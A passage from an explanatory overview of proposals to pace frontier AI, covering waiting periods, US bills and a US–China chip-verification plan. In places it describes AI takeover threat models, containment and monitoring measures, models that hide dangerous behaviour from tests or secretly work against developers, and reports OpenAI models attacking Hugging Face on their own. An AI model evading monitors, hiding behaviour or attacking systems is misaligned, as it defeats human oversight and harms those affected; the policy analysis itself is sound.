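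Anthropic's chief scientist replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three problems with using loss as the limit. One is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of two older OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

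At almost no cost, companies could also change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

A government could instead limit the share of research that AI does with little supervision. At Anthropic this share had reached 26% by August, so the limit might be 50%. Companies could meet the limit by having employees approve hundreds of AI-written changes without reading them. They could also give people plenty of unimportant work, which would lower AI's share without slowing AI down.

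The waiting period is easier to check because evaluators only need to know when training ended and what the company used the model for. It also has loopholes. A company could spread one large improvement over several models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also keep training a model for months while its researchers use an unfinished version.

Any single measure is easy to get round, but using several makes cheating harder. For example, a company that worsens its loss on purpose will still have a model that does well on tests after training. Kaplan suggests tracking loss together with models' overall capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Someone still has to verify the figures, and OpenAI's loss data come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't inspect, so embedded evaluators would be useful here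 too.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest model of the takeoff. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

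That is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Each day of waiting caused 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule but only 2.1 under the 60-day rule. If this ratio doesn't rise again, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months or longer. Amodei's plan would let an agency set a waiting period that long, but he proposes to start at 60 to 90 days.

These results depend on one forecasting model, and they leave out a benefit of waiting that is unrelated to the date of superintelligence. A new model that secretly works against its developers could influence the training of its successor, and waiting gives people a chance to discover the problem first. Two weeks is very little time for that, because some failures appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

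### Have any companies slowed down?

Both leading US companies have delayed some of their work. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI then delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that month. *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

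Anthropic's six-week delay is also substantial relative to the competition. If the leading US companies are one to two months apart, a company could lose its whole lead by waiting six weeks.

It is less clear that either company's progress has slowed. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had a newer internal model. Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model was much more capable than the best one it had released. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow an intelligence explosion if researchers inside the company keep using the new models. Delaying pretraining would slow it more, though the company can still use the idle chips to run experiments or improve its existing models.

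Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, since a company may lose customers months later, but it counts against the claim that investors will immediately punish any caution.

### Promises, the White House Accord and bills in Congress

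Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Altman's promise is voluntary, and Musk's post contains no commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, doubts that companies will restrain themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they aren't sure their competitors will do the same.

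On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as the industry becomes more confident in its safety methods. They didn't explain how anyone would enforce it or mention a role for government. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

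The US government's main step so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord isn't specifically about AI that surpasses people. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the published deadlines don't limit how fast capabilities may grow.

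Several proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth would ban superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

| Measure | Main effect on the pace | Does it bind anyone now? |
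|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None directly; safety teams and outside auditors | No, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | No, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Companies would need approval to release an advanced model | No, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | No, discussion draft |
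| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development | No, not law |

The MONITOR Act's approval rule applies when a company releases a model, but an intelligence explosion could take place before any release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a speed limit, and it would put government evaluators inside the companies. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time.

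Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to do more in most areas. He also thinks companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Are companies free to slow down already?

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that companies are already free to slow down. A single company can do so, as the recent delays show, but it has no assurance that its competitors will slow down too.

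Antitrust law may prevent companies from giving one another that assurance, because it restricts agreements between competitors. AI companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. Sharing test methods is easier to defend than agreeing on when to launch new products. A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not need to make an agreement with one another.

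### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf's main complaint is that the AI industry would be regulating itself. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines, but evaluators who work inside Anthropic only because it invited them don't have that backing.

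Karpf also sees a problem with evaluators' pay, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The money to match those salaries would probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports some of this, because one of its team was offered a job and the public version was heavily redacted. In his second essay, Amodei calls for a law that would make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of the objection. Pay would remain a problem unless the government also paid the evaluators, perhaps from a levy on AI companies, and stopped them from joining those companies soon afterwards.

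OpenAI argued in June that decisions about the pace of AI development "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) prefers a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and national governments. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, but it would probably be too slow to judge each new model, so it would still need expert evaluators.

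Others suspect that pacing is a way to protect Anthropic's position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya says Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, similarly thinks that talk of slowing frontier AI development serves as protection against competitors.

The suspicion is more convincing for some rules than for others. Compulsory testing costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and a power to block models could keep open-weight models off the market. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier reduces the first problem but not the second. But the waiting period would hurt the leader most if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because followers could use their new models immediately.

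### Is pacing too weak?

Some critics think Amodei should stop instead of slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. After the second, he changed this to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if six generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, a 14-day delay for each would add only 84 days. He wants companies to stop, even if their competitors don't, and to raise awareness of the danger.

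Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, and a commitment to stop would be easier to trust if Anthropic named the test result that would trigger it.

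If Anthropic stopped alone, competitors a month or two behind would soon take its place, so the direct delay might be short. Supporters of a unilateral halt hope that such a costly step would persuade the public and governments to act. Nobody can test this in advance, and a company can probably try a halt only once.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning people will get. Staged development can prevent a disaster only if dangerous behaviour shows up in tests while people can still stop the model. If a model can hide this behaviour until it is too powerful to stop, it will pass the tests at every stage.

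## Could the United States and China slow down together?

The United States and China could slow down together if each could check how the other uses its AI chips. Engineers still have to build much of the equipment for such checks, and the two governments have so far agreed on little more than talks.

The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that in the scenario, the US government makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they plausibly would.

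Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that they put its chance at 3–15% and the chance of a nearly unrestrained race at 25–50%. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it.

### Plan A, year by year

| Year | What happens in the scenario | What developers may do |
|---|---|---|
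| 2027–28 | A transparency law changes little, and AI dominates the US presidential election | Race as before |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal, China accepts, and both declare their chips | Run existing models, but train no new ones |
| 2030 | Most of the world has joined, and research restarts in public | Train models up to a shared capability ceiling |
| 2031–34 | Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate | Train models that approach the best human experts |
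| 2035–39 | Capabilities pause at the level of top experts | Use these models widely, including for safety research |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits | Move carefully to superintelligence |

China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. It also shares some American worries, including job losses and AI that escapes control.

In the scenario, without a deal, AI automates coding in early 2030, and software research soon runs at five times today's speed. About a year later it runs at 10,000 times today's speed, and superintelligence arrives. Plan A prevents this by banning rapid, automated self-improvement. Models still improve, but mainly because companies train them on more chips, which inspectors can count and governments can switch off.

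The pause comes in 2035, when AI models reach the level of top experts, because the authors think people could still control such models. Guards search everyone who leaves the data centres, network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. Billions of expert-level AIs then spend about five years working on alignment.

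Kokotajlo, one of the authors, thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve the problem. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. If they don't, Plan A allows the pause to continue.

80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A. His co-author Eli Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% under a race, according to Hamamoto. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than racing.

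### Open research and shared chips

Plan A requires AI companies to publish their algorithms and training methods, under a rule called total research transparency. The models' weights and customers' conversations stay secret. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main way the countries decide what to regulate. They look at one another's research, discuss anything that worries them and perhaps ban it.

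Openness also weakens the motive to race, since rivals could immediately copy a better algorithm. But a secret project could copy it too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, estimates that full openness would let secret projects use about 38% of all progress in capabilities. If auditors worked in isolation and revealed almost nothing, the figure would fall to 7%, but the rest of the world would learn almost nothing about whether the models were safe. Openness would also give companies less reason to pay for safety research, since competitors could copy it, so the paper proposes large public subsidies.

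The plan also spreads chips more evenly. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the compute before the deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no single company or government controls the most capable AI.

All these new chips would make a race much faster if the deal collapsed. One proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada, where the United States could do the same. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could capture them. Both would then fall back on stored chips, in roughly the old proportions.

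### Counting the chips

Inspectors can find most AI chips by following sales records, because only a handful of factories make them, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

Plan A measures compute in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than about 2,800, or 0.001% of the world's supply. About 1% of sales remain untraced. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

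A chip could also help prove where it is. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns the signed number. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because a computer elsewhere could then answer for the chip.

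### Checking what the chips do

It is harder to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one, because the same chips can do both. One difference is that training requires the chips to exchange more data. Thousands of chips training a model together have to keep sharing large updates to its weights, while answering customers mostly means sending text.

Inspectors could remove the fast cables between racks of chips and limit each rack to, say, 10 megabytes a second. At that speed, an update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send, while standard training needs one every few seconds. Developers could compress the updates a hundredfold, which would cut the time to about 17 minutes, and exchange them less often. The limit would therefore slow training a lot but not make it impossible.

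Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic and repeat a random sample of its work. If an approved model produces the same output from the same input, the chips did what their owner declared. If one answer in 1,000 is fake, inspectors who repeat 5,000 answers have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one. If only one answer in 100,000 is fake, the chance falls to about 5%, though the owner also gains much less by cheating.

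This method has practical problems. Chips don't always produce the same result twice unless the software forces them to. Inspectors who repeat the work on their own computers might see trade secrets or customers' conversations. A company could also use work that passes inspection to cheat, by having its approved model attempt millions of problems and then training a new model on the results at a small secret site.

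Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost of the hardware at several billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with what companies spend on AI, so the main question is whether a government determined to cheat could defeat the devices.

### Secret sites and better algorithms

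Even a small share of the world's chips can be a large number. The declaration threshold implies a world supply of about 280 million H100-equivalents. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate of 0.5% for the share that a competent secret project would hide. If China hid that share, it would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 14 training runs of 100,000 chips each.

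A secret project would still be far behind, with about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, according to a comment from the plan's side on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The comment gives such a project about a 10% chance of secretly reaching the level of top experts before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates a risk of about 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other countries to act. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team remains very unsure about these estimates.

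The danger from secret training sites grows as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes a million chips to train today and a secret site has 10,000. The site can train the model once training becomes a hundred times as efficient.

| Training efficiency doubles every | Secret site has enough chips after |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months (the recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use) | 2½ years |
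| 9 months (the average for GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026) | 5 years |
| 45 months (ten times slower than the recent estimate) | 25 years |

If the site trained for ten times as long, it would need only a tenfold improvement, which would halve all these times. But many new methods work only with large amounts of compute, so a small site would gain less than the table suggests.

An agreement on chips can therefore last for decades only if it also slows research on algorithms. One reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict what researchers may publish or tell one another. Kokotajlo replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but said he was open to them if there were political will for them.

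Politics could end the deal before better algorithms do. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Plan A estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, a deal has a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. This is why Plan A proposes using the time to build better AI researchers instead of just waiting.

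### A full halt

Researchers at MIRI want a full halt instead. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a complete draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets, but they consider racing even more dangerous.

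MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written. He argues, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that people who work with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

A halt is also easier to enforce. Regulators would only have to prevent large training runs, whereas under Plan A they also have to judge which new models are safe. Plan A says a halt might be the better choice, but recommends against it on the grounds that it would probably collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have spent those years studying weaker models, so they might know less about alignment when the race resumed.

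The choice therefore depends on how long a deal would last and how much expert-level AI would help. If a halt could last 50 years, there would be little reason to risk building a billion AI experts in 2035. If it would last only eight years, people would need help from better AI to make enough progress in time.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from 2025, relies on threats. A state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. Supporters of MAIM think the major powers already face this threat. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because they expect retaliation.

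| | Plan A | Full halt | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Little, if both sides can inspect, but both must keep wanting the deal | The same | None |
| Detection | Find nearly all chips and check that training stays within the limits | Find nearly all chips and check that no large training takes place | Notice a rival's dangerous project in time to stop it |
| Danger | Superintelligence is very dangerous, but people can control expert-level AI | Even expert-level AI is too dangerous to build with today's methods | A rival's dominance is a sufficient threat, whether or not AI escapes control |

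Deterrence needs the least cooperation, but it would work worst in a fast software intelligence explosion, which could happen inside one company's ordinary data centres. Rivals might notice too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake and start a war. Plan A also relies on the threat of destruction, but it adds inspections and puts the data centres where their owners can destroy them without bombing another country's territory.

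### What the two governments have done

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if an AI system attacked foreign computers on its own, the way OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because the other government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

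Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

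None of these announcements lets either country inspect the other's data centres or limits what companies may train. China's phrase doesn't commit it to slowing down either, since a government can race while believing its AI is under control. The talks do show that both leaders are willing to discuss the subject, which any deal would require.

### Is the plan a political fantasy?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also control parts of the chip supply, and would demand security guarantees or exemptions in return. Mowshowitz quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are put there because Canada is an easy target for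 the United States.

Mowshowitz thinks the hosts would agree if they were paid enough. He says critics who object that America or China would never sign should work on an alternative. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't make Plan A more likely. Its authors also give it low odds, which suggests that they largely agree with the critics about its chances.

The plan lacks a good way for the countries to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if one country thinks another is doing something unsafe, its main options are to complain or to destroy data centres. A workable treaty would need steps in between, such as an emergency inspection or a temporary halt at a single site.

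Other critics fear that governments would abuse the controls. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that several compared the controls to an "Orwellian dystopia". The rules target companies with thousands of expensive chips, so they would hardly affect ordinary computer users at first. They would have to reach much further if people could one day train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

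Governments could also make Plan A more authoritarian after signing it. A defender of the plan concedes this but says the same is true of the alternatives. Plan A would at least give more companies in more countries access to frontier AI, and let the public see how companies train it. This is a good answer to the fear that one company or president will control everything. It is a weaker answer to the fear that the American and Chinese governments will together control everyone else, because they would agree on the rules before inviting other countries.

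Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese developers build on American advances, US rules would slow China too. They would also let the government test the monitoring devices at home before relying on them abroad.

### A faster race if the deal fails

Tom Davidson raises the most worrying objection. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The paper estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

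A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that an explosion could finish in a day, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on that speed, since a two-month explosion would also leave far less time to react than a year-long one.

Davidson also doubts that the countries would destroy the data centres. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States before the destruction but only a tenth as much afterwards, because both would have to go back to their stored chips. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. If a president hesitated for a few days, it might be too late.

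One reply is that the threat is more believable when the data centres are near a rival's army. China would have a reason to seize the American data centres in Mongolia, and the United States would rather destroy them than lose them. This depends on China noticing the cheating and moving quickly.

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan: stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Supporters of Plan A object that software leaks to secret projects, whereas governments can guard chips. With plenty of compute, companies can also use safer but less efficient models, such as ones that reason in text people can read. Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage. But governments could start with his plan and add chips later, while few would agree to destroy chips worth trillions of dollars if Plan A turned out to be the wrong choice.

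The paper's own estimates give Davidson some support. They make a breakdown of the deal (50%) much more likely than a successful secret project (10–20%). Extra chips make a breakdown more dangerous, so the paper's plan is better only if those chips make AI enough safer during the deal to outweigh the risk of a faster race afterwards.
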